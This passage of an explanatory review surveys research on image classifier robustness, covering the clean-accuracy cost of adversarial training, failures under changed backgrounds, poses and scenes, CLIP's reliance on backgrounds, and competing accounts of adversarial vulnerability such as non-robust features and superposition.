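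One of their experiments does fit the pattern from adversarial training, in which training against changes within a pixel budget gives little protection beyond that budget. They trained a standard network further on images with geometric masks over them. The network then coped with masks of new shapes and sizes, but not with masks in new colours.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but not what an ordinary network would have achieved. Bunzel aimed to provide this comparison for 186 networks on RobustBench. The gap in clean accuracy depends heavily on the choice of ordinary network.

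Robust networks are less accurate than the best ordinary classifier for each benchmark, by an average of 12.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.9 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The gap is 29.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but in a hundred categories. This comparison matters to someone who wants to deploy the best available system, but it overstates how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary classifiers often have better designs and sometimes far more training data.

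Comparing networks of the same design is a fairer test of the method. Bunzel had exact matches for all 30 ImageNet networks, with an average loss of 8.5 points, but for only 41 of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks (average loss 7.9 points) and 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 networks (14.0 points). These figures still mix old and new training methods, and the ordinary accuracies come from various publications rather than one controlled experiment.

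Robust networks now lose less clean accuracy than they used to. On ImageNet, their average clean accuracy rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, while the best ordinary classifier improved from 87.5% to 91.0%. On CIFAR-10, the robust system closest to the best ordinary classifier in clean accuracy is 4.3 points behind it. This system combines an ordinary network with a robust one, and has 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher than that of the leaderboard's own ordinary network, but its robust accuracy is 5.65 points below that of the leaderboard's best entry.

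## Familiar objects in unfamiliar scenes

Robust networks lose some clean accuracy, which is measured on images from the same collection as the training images. Ordinary networks can lose far more accuracy than this when the test photographs come from elsewhere, even without an attacker. Researchers have measured this larger loss by changing the place, the background, the other objects in the scene or the object's pose, while keeping everything else as constant as they could.

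### A new place

After the cow pictures, Beery and colleagues turned to camera traps, which take pictures when something warm or moving passes by. A camera trap stays in one spot, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the framing. The team used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 categories of animal such as coyote and bobcat. They trained a network on images from ten of the cameras, then tested it on images those cameras took on other days and on images from nine cameras not used in training. Both tests covered the same region and a similar mix of species.

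The network mislabelled 19.1% of the animal images from the familiar cameras and 41.0% of those from the new ones. Cropping every image to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.1% and 19.6%. This roughly halved the gap, from 21.9 percentage points to 11.5, so the surroundings probably account for much of it. But even with cropping, the error rate was more than twice as high at the new cameras. A new location also brings different lighting, a different camera angle and sometimes a different kind of flash, and this experiment can't separate their effects.

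Training on more images from the same locations helped little. Accuracy on cropped images from new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of each camera's training images and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimated that a category needs about 20 times as many training examples to reach the same error rate at new locations as at familiar ones. They expect the gap to narrow with many more than ten training locations.

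The team also trained detectors, which draw a box around each animal, and found that locating an animal was easier than naming it. Average precision, a standard score for detectors, was about 77% at familiar locations and 71% at new ones. It rose to about 85% at both when the detectors could use the most confident result from a short burst of pictures.

### A new background

To isolate the effect of the background, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used software to cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and paste them onto backgrounds from other photographs. The objects came from nine broad categories, such as dog, bird and insect. Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which could also cause errors. The researchers therefore made two versions of the test, one with backgrounds from the object's own category and one with backgrounds from random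 categories. Both versions contain the same kinds of flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much the network depends on the background's category.

A ResNet-50 (a standard network design) trained on the nine categories got 96.3% of the original images right. Its accuracy was 89.9% with backgrounds from the same category and 75.6% with backgrounds from random categories. About 6 of the 21 points lost therefore come from pasting and other side effects, and about 14 from the background's category. For a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, the background's category made a difference of only 6 points. Xiao and colleagues found that neither ImageNet's finer categories nor its larger number of images explained much of why the gap was smaller. Adversarial training didn't reduce the gap, but training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds nearly removed it.

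Backgrounds are also informative on their own. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the object covered up, classified 40% to 50% of the test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A small part of this accuracy may come from the size of the covered area, which hints at the size of the object.

For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found some background that made the network answer with the background's category. This figure can't be compared with the 14 points, because it comes from a search for the worst background for each object. In the notation for worst-case losses, the maximum is inside the average, as it is for adversarial perturbations. A few backgrounds caused many of the errors, however. One insect background made a network answer "insect" for 52% of the non-insect objects.

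Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were also better at guessing the category from the background alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. A network that is better at using the background is therefore not necessarily more easily misled by it.

### Other objects in the scene

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, added one object to an otherwise unchanged scene and tested detectors that label each object they find. In their best-known example, they pasted an elephant from another photograph at different positions in a photograph of a living room. The detector missed the elephant at several positions and labelled it a chair at one. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and changed a chair's label to "couch".

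They then measured the effect in 29 photographs, moving the pasted object five pixels at a time. At 20.6% of the positions, the boxes and labels for the original objects no longer matched the earlier results well. The figure was 4.5% when they counted only cases where the pasted object covered none of the others. Much of the disruption therefore seems to come from objects being covered, which is a less surprising failure. The pasted objects' unnaturally sharp edges may also contribute. Still, some of the changes affected objects that the pasted object did not touch.

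Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that detectors mix features of an object with features of whatever is near it. They illustrate this with a partly visible cat that a detector labelled a zebra. The label stayed the same when they blacked out everything outside the cat's box, but changed to "cat" when they also blacked out the non-cat pixels inside the box. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". The cat's pixels were the same throughout, though a single picture can't show how common this is.

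Some newer detectors are also sensitive to where an object is. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested Grounding DINO, which looks for whatever a user describes in words, by using an image generator to insert objects at random positions in photographs of streets. Whether the detector missed an object depended more on where the object was than on what it was. Even when the inserted object was always a robot, the misses clustered in certain parts of the road.

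### An unusual pose

An object's pose alone can make an image unfamiliar. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used detailed 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet categories, mostly vehicles and street furniture. They rendered each one against a plain background, so that only the object's position and orientation changed. Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled 83.2% of the images correctly on ordinary views, but its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.1% on random poses.

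Rotation alone cannot account for the whole fall, because the random poses also varied the object's distance from the camera. The network did best when the object was close, so some of the errors must involve objects that were very small in the picture. To test rotation more directly, the researchers started from poses that the network labelled correctly and changed one angle at a time. A turn of only 8 to 10 degrees could be enough to produce an error. Lighting mattered much less. Adding misclassified poses of the 30 objects to the training data did not help the network classify other objects from the same categories, such as a different school bus.

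*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 people, five leading vision networks and several vision-language models, which accept both images and text. The test used rendered pictures of 51 objects, upright and rotated, without a background. Each picture came with two possible labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table gives some of the results.

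| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The test is somewhat unfair to networks, since the researchers picked nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong. On the pictures that EfficientNet got right, the five vision networks averaged 80%, and people were still nearly perfect. But when a picture appeared for only 40 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, people were about as accurate as the networks, although they made different mistakes. Networks tended to go wrong when a detail was misleading. For example, they labelled a stretcher a matchstick, apparently because of its legs.

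Gemini's score shows that by 2024 at least one model had no serious difficulty with these poses. Ollikka and colleagues could not tell whether this came from how Gemini processes a picture or from its training data.

### Ordinary objects in ordinary homes

Rendered and pasted images allow precise control, but they don't look quite like photographs. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had people photograph real objects in their own homes. An app assigned each worker an object, one of four kinds of room to put it in, an orientation and a camera angle. The app chose these settings at random so that the room, for example, would no longer help identify the object. The resulting test set contains 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

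On those shared categories, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet itself. In a small pilot study, people named the objects in the photographs correctly about 95% of the time. To find out what caused the drop, Barbu and colleagues compared the best and worst settings for each category. The difference was about 15 points for the room, 20 for the rotation and 15 for the camera angle.

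These differences are probably overestimates. Ranking the settings separately for each category will put some ahead by chance, even if the setting makes no difference. The problem is worst for rotation, which had 50 possible settings and only about 160 photographs per category.

Another cause, according to *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020), is that ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up, while ObjectNet photographs tend to include other things. Borji drew a box around the named object in each of 18,574 photographs and gave the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points compared with his own tests on whole photographs. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. He estimates that cropping recovers 10 to 15 points of the loss when compared with the figures Barbu and colleagues published. A large gap remains, so clutter and small objects are only part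 of the explanation.

Changes that affect the whole image, such as blur, also cause errors. In their 2021 review, Drenkow and colleagues report that accuracy often falls by as much as 30% to 40% on naturally degraded images.

### More varied training data

These early results come from networks trained on fairly small, tidy collections of images. A network trained on pictures of cows in enough different places might no longer rely on grass to recognize them. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was an important test of this idea. It was trained on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors, and its training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. To classify a photograph, one writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a cow", and picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot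 classification because CLIP needs no training on the benchmark's own photographs.

CLIP did unusually well on several test sets that are hard for ImageNet networks, including ObjectNet. But a network that is better in general will usually do better on a shifted test too. Effective robustness corrects for this. Researchers measure many networks on both ImageNet and the shifted test, and fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts the second accuracy from the first. The effective robustness of a network $g$ is how far it lies above the curve:

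$$\rho(g) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(g) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(g)\big)$$

If networks with 76% accuracy on ImageNet typically get 35% on the shifted test, a network with the same ImageNet accuracy that gets 55% has an effective robustness of 20 points. A network that improves on both tests by moving along the curve gains no effective robustness.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) computed a version of effective robustness for 89 models, using photographs in which a category's usual spurious features were weak or missing. Attaching a new final layer, trained on ImageNet, to CLIP's unchanged image encoder significantly reduced effective robustness. Since the encoder's features were the same, the loss must come from how the new layer used them. Adversarially trained networks had the lowest effective robustness of all the groups, which is some evidence that resistance to small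 perturbations does not carry over to unfamiliar scenes.

CLIP might also have done well because its huge training set contained near-copies of the test photographs. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tests this explanation. The researchers started with 200 million captioned images and removed those too similar to the test images, so that the rest were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's training images are. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images did only slightly worse, with the largest relative drop, 11%, on a test set of sketches.

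So near-copies are not the main explanation. But this doesn't show how well CLIP would do in settings that are rare in its own training data, because removing near-copies of a particular cow on a beach leaves plenty of images of other cows on other beaches. A shift is always relative to some training distribution, and scenes that are rare in ImageNet may be common in CLIP's training data.

### Backgrounds that are hard for CLIP

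Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal in 2024 to find CLIP's own weaknesses. They divided photographs from 45 ImageNet animal categories into a group with common backgrounds and a group with uncommon ones, which they chose because CLIP did badly on them. All the photographs are natural and unedited, according to *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026). *SwordBench* (2026) recounts that CLIP models classified the animals well against common backgrounds but much less well against uncommon ones.

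Because of how Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds, the size of the drop is a poor guide to how often CLIP fails in general, or whether it is worse than other networks. The drop does show that CLIP still depended on backgrounds after training on hundreds of millions of images. Some of it could have other causes, though, because the two groups contain different individual animals. For example, a bear on grass may be further away than a bear on snow, or partly hidden.

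Tests that pair the same objects with different backgrounds avoid this problem. Waterbirds is a benchmark of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds over water but 70.1% over land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% over land and 90.5% over water. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) describes another test, in which CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs. CLIP was right only about 42% of the time for spiders on a beach, below the 50% expected from guessing.

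Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested newer models on Waterbirds and reported each model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. CLIP scored 31.5%, and SAM 3, a model that outlines objects named in words, scored 38.0%. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-Thinking scored 86.5% on all the pictures but 70.6% on its worst combination, even though its instructions were to ignore the background.

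CLIP's 31.5% is far below the 70.1% from the earlier test. The two teams may have used different versions of CLIP or different captions, and zero-shot results can depend heavily on both. CLIP also got only 60.0% of all the pictures right in the 2026 test, so some of its errors may come from the unusual label "landbird" rather than from the backgrounds. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resists spurious correlations better than ordinary classifiers built on a single layer of weights, and that larger versions do better. Ambiguous names, such as "crane" for both a bird and a machine, caused it more trouble.

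If backgrounds cause the errors, removing them should help. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a separate network to outline every object in a picture, then had a classifier look at each object on its own. Accuracy rose on all five benchmarks they tried, including CounterAnimal, and came close to 100% on Waterbirds. However, it is hard to know which outline contains the object to be classified. To measure the method's potential, they picked the outline for which the classifier was most confident of the correct label. That label isn't available in practice, and trying several outlines also gives the classifier several chances to be right.

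### How accuracy changes with distance

Most of these tests divide backgrounds into two groups, usual and unusual. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how accuracy changes as the background becomes less and less related to the object. For this they needed a distance between categories. In the last layer of a classifier, each category $i$ has its own list of weights $u_i$, and categories that look alike tend to have similar lists. The distance between two categories is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists:

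$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\| \, \|u_j\|}$$

The researchers put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. They then removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and pasted in other objects that were increasingly far from the original by this average. For example, they might replace a bird with a similar bird, then with an unrelated animal, then with a household appliance.

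They tested 35 models, and in every one accuracy fell as the distance grew, including CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. Accuracy was between 9 and 19 percentage points lower for the most distant pairs than for the closest. The trend remained after they allowed for the size and position of the object and for how visible the pasted edges were.

The decline came mostly from natural scenes, and in some scenes with human-made surroundings accuracy rose with distance. Accuracy also followed a different curve when Bersch and colleagues measured distance by the meanings of the category names. The result is therefore about similarity as image classifiers represent it, which may not match a person's idea of a strange combination.

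The study also repeated older tests that showed models only the object or only the background. With the object removed, six representative models still chose the right category out of a thousand 13.3% of the time. With the object on a black, white or noisy background, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. Part of that loss may come from cutting the object out, but the result suggests that an ordinary background helps more than no background.

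### When the background is good evidence

Some researchers object to treating every use of the background as an error. Borji calls context a double-edged sword and thinks discarding it would be unwise, because much of networks' success depends on it and people rely on it heavily too. Xiao and colleagues similarly note that blurred or distorted objects may be impossible to recognise without their surroundings.

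The example of the farm and the coast shows how much weight a background deserves. There, 475 of the 500 beach pictures showed gulls and 25 showed cows. Let $B$ be the background and $O$ the pixels of the animal itself. If the animal looks the same wherever it stands, Bayes' rule gives the odds of cow against gull as

$$\frac{P(\text{cow} \mid B, O)}{P(\text{gull} \mid B, O)} = \frac{P(\text{cow} \mid B)}{P(\text{gull} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(O \mid \text{cow})}{P(O \mid \text{gull})}$$

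On the beach, the first fraction is 25/475, or 1 to 19. Suppose the animal is a distant blur, twice as likely to come from a cow as from a gull. The odds are then 2 to 19, so the chance of a cow is about 10%, and "gull" is the right answer. Now suppose the animal is in plain view and its pixels are 100 times as likely to come from a cow as from a gull. The odds become 100 to 19, or an 84% chance of a cow. A classifier that used the background correctly would therefore still recognise a clearly visible cow on the beach.

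Using the background can therefore cause errors in two ways. The classifier may give the background so much weight that it overrides clear evidence from the object. Or it may weigh the background correctly for the training data but then be used in a place where the proportions are different. On a beach with as many cows as gulls, for example, the chance that the blur is a cow is 67%, but a classifier trained on the original pictures would still label it a gull.

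Bersch and colleagues found signs of the first kind of error in ViT-B/16, a network that divides an image into small patches and combines information from them. In some of the pictures the network misclassified, many individual patches pointed to the correct object. The researchers used the patches to re-rank the network's answers, which raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points. They measured this gain on the same pictures they used to develop the method, so it could be smaller on new ones.

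People seem to handle the conflict better. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite older experiments in which people recognised objects out of context but took longer to do so. A network that processes each image in a single pass can't spend more time on difficult images.

A classifier that always follows the background may have a good average score and still miss the cases its users care about most. Beery and colleagues note that rare and novel events are often the most important in wildlife monitoring. A network that rules out an animal because of the scenery would be useless to someone looking for a species outside its known range.

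The second kind of error depends on where the classifier will be used, which no one can tell from the training pictures alone. In the camera-trap data, each location had its own mix of species. A biologist whose cameras stay in place could reasonably let the network use the scenery as a clue, since the animals that visited a site last week will probably visit it again. If the biologist moves the cameras, the same clue can make the network less accurate.

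## Whether the two failures share a source

A classifier that has learned to use scenery does well until the scenery changes. Adversarial perturbations might work similarly, by altering some other clue that predicts the label but that people don't see as part of the object. If so, a method that teaches classifiers to ignore such clues could fix both failures. To test this idea, researchers have examined which clues networks use and what perturbations change. They have also fixed one failure and measured the effect on the other.

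### Shortcuts and texture

A shortcut is a rule, such as "beach, therefore gull", that works on images like the training images but fails under other conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) discusses shortcuts in biological and artificial networks, and in language processing and vision. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn easy features rather than those that make up the object.

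Surface texture may be one of these easy features. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters, classify objects by texture or by shape. They used an algorithm called style transfer to repaint 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with textures from 48 pictures, such as elephant skin. This produced 1,280 "cue-conflict" images. One showed a cat with elephant skin, which ResNet-50 labelled an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence.

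The four networks in the test had classified all the original pictures correctly, so neither the shapes nor the textures were too hard for them on their own. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% of AlexNet's and 22.1% of ResNet-50's. The training images seem to matter more here than the network's design. After a ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category, its share of shape answers was 81%.

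However, cue-conflict images may exaggerate the preference for texture, because style transfer also applies the texture to the background. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes an experiment that replaced this background with white and then gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose as the textured background returned.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, instead of using images whose cues conflict, and measured how much accuracy was left. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture. It kept only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. People kept 76% in the shuffled test, and a ResNet-50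 with a more modern training recipe kept 62%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mostly on local shape. But by their own measures, the smoothing removes only about half of the texture, while the shuffling removes more than 80% of the shape, so the 80% accuracy figure may understate how much the network needs texture.

Early ImageNet networks depended on small-scale detail much more than people do. This only partly fits the idea of a shared source. An elephant's skin is part of the animal, unlike the grass around a cow, so a network that recognises the skin is using a real feature of the elephant, though not the one people would use. The elephant skin on the cat is also easy to see, so the experiment doesn't test changes too small to notice.

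### A training set that looks mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for predictive patterns inside the perturbations themselves. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two categories, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

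$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some of the correlation remains after the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\Big[\min_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a feature averages +0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs. If an attacker can move it by 0.8 within the budget, its worst-case average correlation is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The feature is useful but non-robust because it helps on ordinary images and points to the wrong label under attack. ERM does not penalize a classifier for using it.

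To find out whether real networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set from CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. Choose a wrong target label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always the next category in the list.
3. Perturb the image slightly until the classifier gives it the target label.
4. Store the perturbed image with the target label as if it were correct.
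5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these pairs, then test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the perturbations had a total length of 0.5, or about 2/255 per value if spread evenly. To a person, the new training set looks like photographs with wrong labels. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on it when tested on normal images.

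| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Accuracy is lower with fixed targets, but the result is more striking. If every picture of a dog is labelled "frog" in training, a classifier that learns from the visible animal will call dogs frogs in the test and get almost everything wrong. The classifier got 43.7% right, against 10% for guessing, so it must have learned from the perturbations. The patterns that pushed a dog towards "frog" also occur in real photographs of frogs. With random targets, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features, because the perturbations shift these slightly towards the new label.

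*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raises the possibility that the second classifier merely copies the first. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two classifiers have different designs, so the second can't be copying the first one's weights. They hypothesize that it copies features instead.

Shared features would also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. The designs that learned more from these images were easier to fool with perturbations computed for the original network.

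### Perturbations that teach nothing

The experiment shows that some perturbations contain useful features, but others may not. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make perturbations without them. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture bluer, since planes often appear against the sky, and another network could learn from the blue. To avoid this, he trained ten more networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ for the same task and looked for a perturbed image $x'$ that minimises

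$$L(t, f(x')) + \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} L(y, f_i(x'))$$

The first term pushes the target network $f$ towards the wrong label $t$. The second keeps the other ten networks predicting the correct label $y$, which discourages any change that would lead networks in general to predict $t$.

At a budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but produced the same wrong label in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD perturbations. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment. A classifier trained on PGD images reached 23.7% accuracy on normal test images, while one trained on his own images reached 2.5%. The classifier trained on his images had learned the visible rule instead, and gave test images the shifted label 75.9% of the time.

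He also built a task in which a network becomes fragile although the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images until it fitted nearly all of them, including the mislabelled ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

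Ilyas and colleagues accept these results. They claimed that useful non-robust features cause some of the vulnerability. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their account of transfer, since the perturbations from which a classifier learns nothing also don't transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. A classifier could use no non-robust features and still have such blind spots.

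### Useful to whom

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features should count as features. They made one set of images containing mainly the features that an ordinary classifier uses, and another with mainly those that an adversarially trained classifier uses. They then trained networks on each set in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels, the networks learned to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. Finally, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned.

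Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by that of a network trained the same way on normal images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Similarly, perturbations transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. They therefore call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one training method.

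This makes the network's architecture an unlikely main cause of the shared vulnerability, but it does not invalidate the relabelling experiment. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in the training images to trigger a label. However, nobody planted the non-robust features in CIFAR-10, and they predict the labels of untouched photographs. A network that learns without labels may discard faint patterns that are little use for its own task.

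Li and colleagues also retested a companion experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues had trained classifiers in the ordinary way on images with only robust features and found them fairly robust. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, one such classifier had a robust accuracy of 12.37%, and one trained with one of the label-free methods had 0.23%. Removing fragile features from the data is therefore not enough to make a network robust.

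### Geometry and crowded features

Some explanations don't depend on what the network has learned. In a space with many dimensions, almost every point is close to the edge of any large region. For example, if a region covers half the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, fewer than one point in a million lies more than 0.1 from it. A classifier that splits such a sphere into two equal parts has a border near almost every point, whatever features it uses. But photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and this argument alone can't explain why a second network learns to recognise frogs from perturbed dogs.

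Ilyas and colleagues offer a geometric account that does involve features. Suppose the category shifts one measurement of an image by ±1, with a standard deviation of 1, and another by ±0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second measurement is more reliable, since its shift is twice its standard deviation. When nobody attacks, the most accurate linear classifier weights each measurement by its shift divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 40. A typical positive image scores 1 + 4 = 5. If an attacker lowers the second measurement by 0.2, the score falls by 8 and the label changes. The same change to the first measurement lowers the score by only 0.2. The classifier is vulnerable because it scales each measurement by its variance, while the limit on the attacker's changes treats both measurements alike.

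The way a network stores its features could also make it fragile. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal values. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles, but it can hold 100 features if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. It works well as long as few features are active at once. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the others add a false signal to feature $j$:

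$$\sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_i \cdot v_j)$$

Suppose 100 features each overlap with the "gibbon" feature by 0.05, and a gibbon signal below 0.2 has no effect on the network's output. An ordinary picture that activates two of these features at strength 1 produces a false signal of 0.1, which is too small to matter. An attacker who raises all 100 features by 0.05 produces a false signal of 0.25, which is large enough to affect the output.

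*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had found that vulnerability rises with superposition in small artificial networks, but made no firm claim about real ones. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. More superposition generally meant more vulnerability, except that vulnerability dipped where features sat in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

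The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet set or exactly measure their superposition. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's values from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt these values more accurately for adversarially trained ResNet-18s, which suggests that the features in those networks overlap less. In the last stage of an attacked network, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, but single-step attacks activated only 1.02 times as many. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues for the same mechanism, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) studies the link with adversarial training in the same kind of toy model.

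If superposition is a major cause of adversarial vulnerability, the two failures could have quite different sources. An attacker could exploit the overlap between features even if all of them were core features, such as an ear or a hoof, so a classifier that ignored all backgrounds would still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

### Fixing one failure and measuring the other

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make networks more dependent on backgrounds. If both failures came from the same features, training against perturbations should reduce that dependence.

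They explain this with a linear model that predicts a number $y$ as $\theta^\top x$ and has a squared error. The attacker's best perturbation gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon} \big(y - \theta^\top (x+\delta)\big)^2 = \big(|y - \theta^\top x| + \epsilon \|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

so adversarial training penalises the size of the weights, and the type of budget decides how to measure that size. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature both match $y$ perfectly in the training data. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each. If the budget limits the total length of the perturbation (an $\ell_2$ budget, $p = 2$), the penalty is $\epsilon$ in the first case and $0.71\epsilon$ in the second. Using the spurious feature pays, because the attacker has to spread the budget over both.

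If the budget limits each value separately (an $\ell_\infty$ budget, such as 8/255 per pixel), the penalty is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. This equals $\epsilon$ either way, so there is no such incentive. But if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core feature, a weight of one third on it is enough, and the penalty falls to $\epsilon/3$. An $\ell_\infty$ budget therefore favors spurious features when they are larger than the core ones.

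Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten with an $\ell_2$ budget and ten with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. On the background test of Xiao and colleagues, nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks lost more accuracy from mismatched backgrounds than ordinary networks did. The ResNet-50 with the largest $\ell_2$ budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds than ordinary networks did.

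Some of this could be a side effect of the networks' lower clean accuracy, since Xiao and colleagues found that less accurate networks lose more when the background is misleading. Moayeri and colleagues partly allowed for this by dividing each network's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ImageNet. After adversarial training, this ratio was lower for ObjectNet, which changes rooms and viewpoints. It was about the same for images with blur, noise and similar corruptions, which leave the link between object and background intact. Comparing the adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of equally low ImageNet accuracy would be a stricter test.

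They also added a spurious feature to CIFAR-10 by tinting images slightly red or green, so that the tint predicted the category, and kept the same correlation in the test images. A stronger correlation raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it raised clean accuracy. In this artificial case, removing the spurious feature would make the classifier easier to attack.

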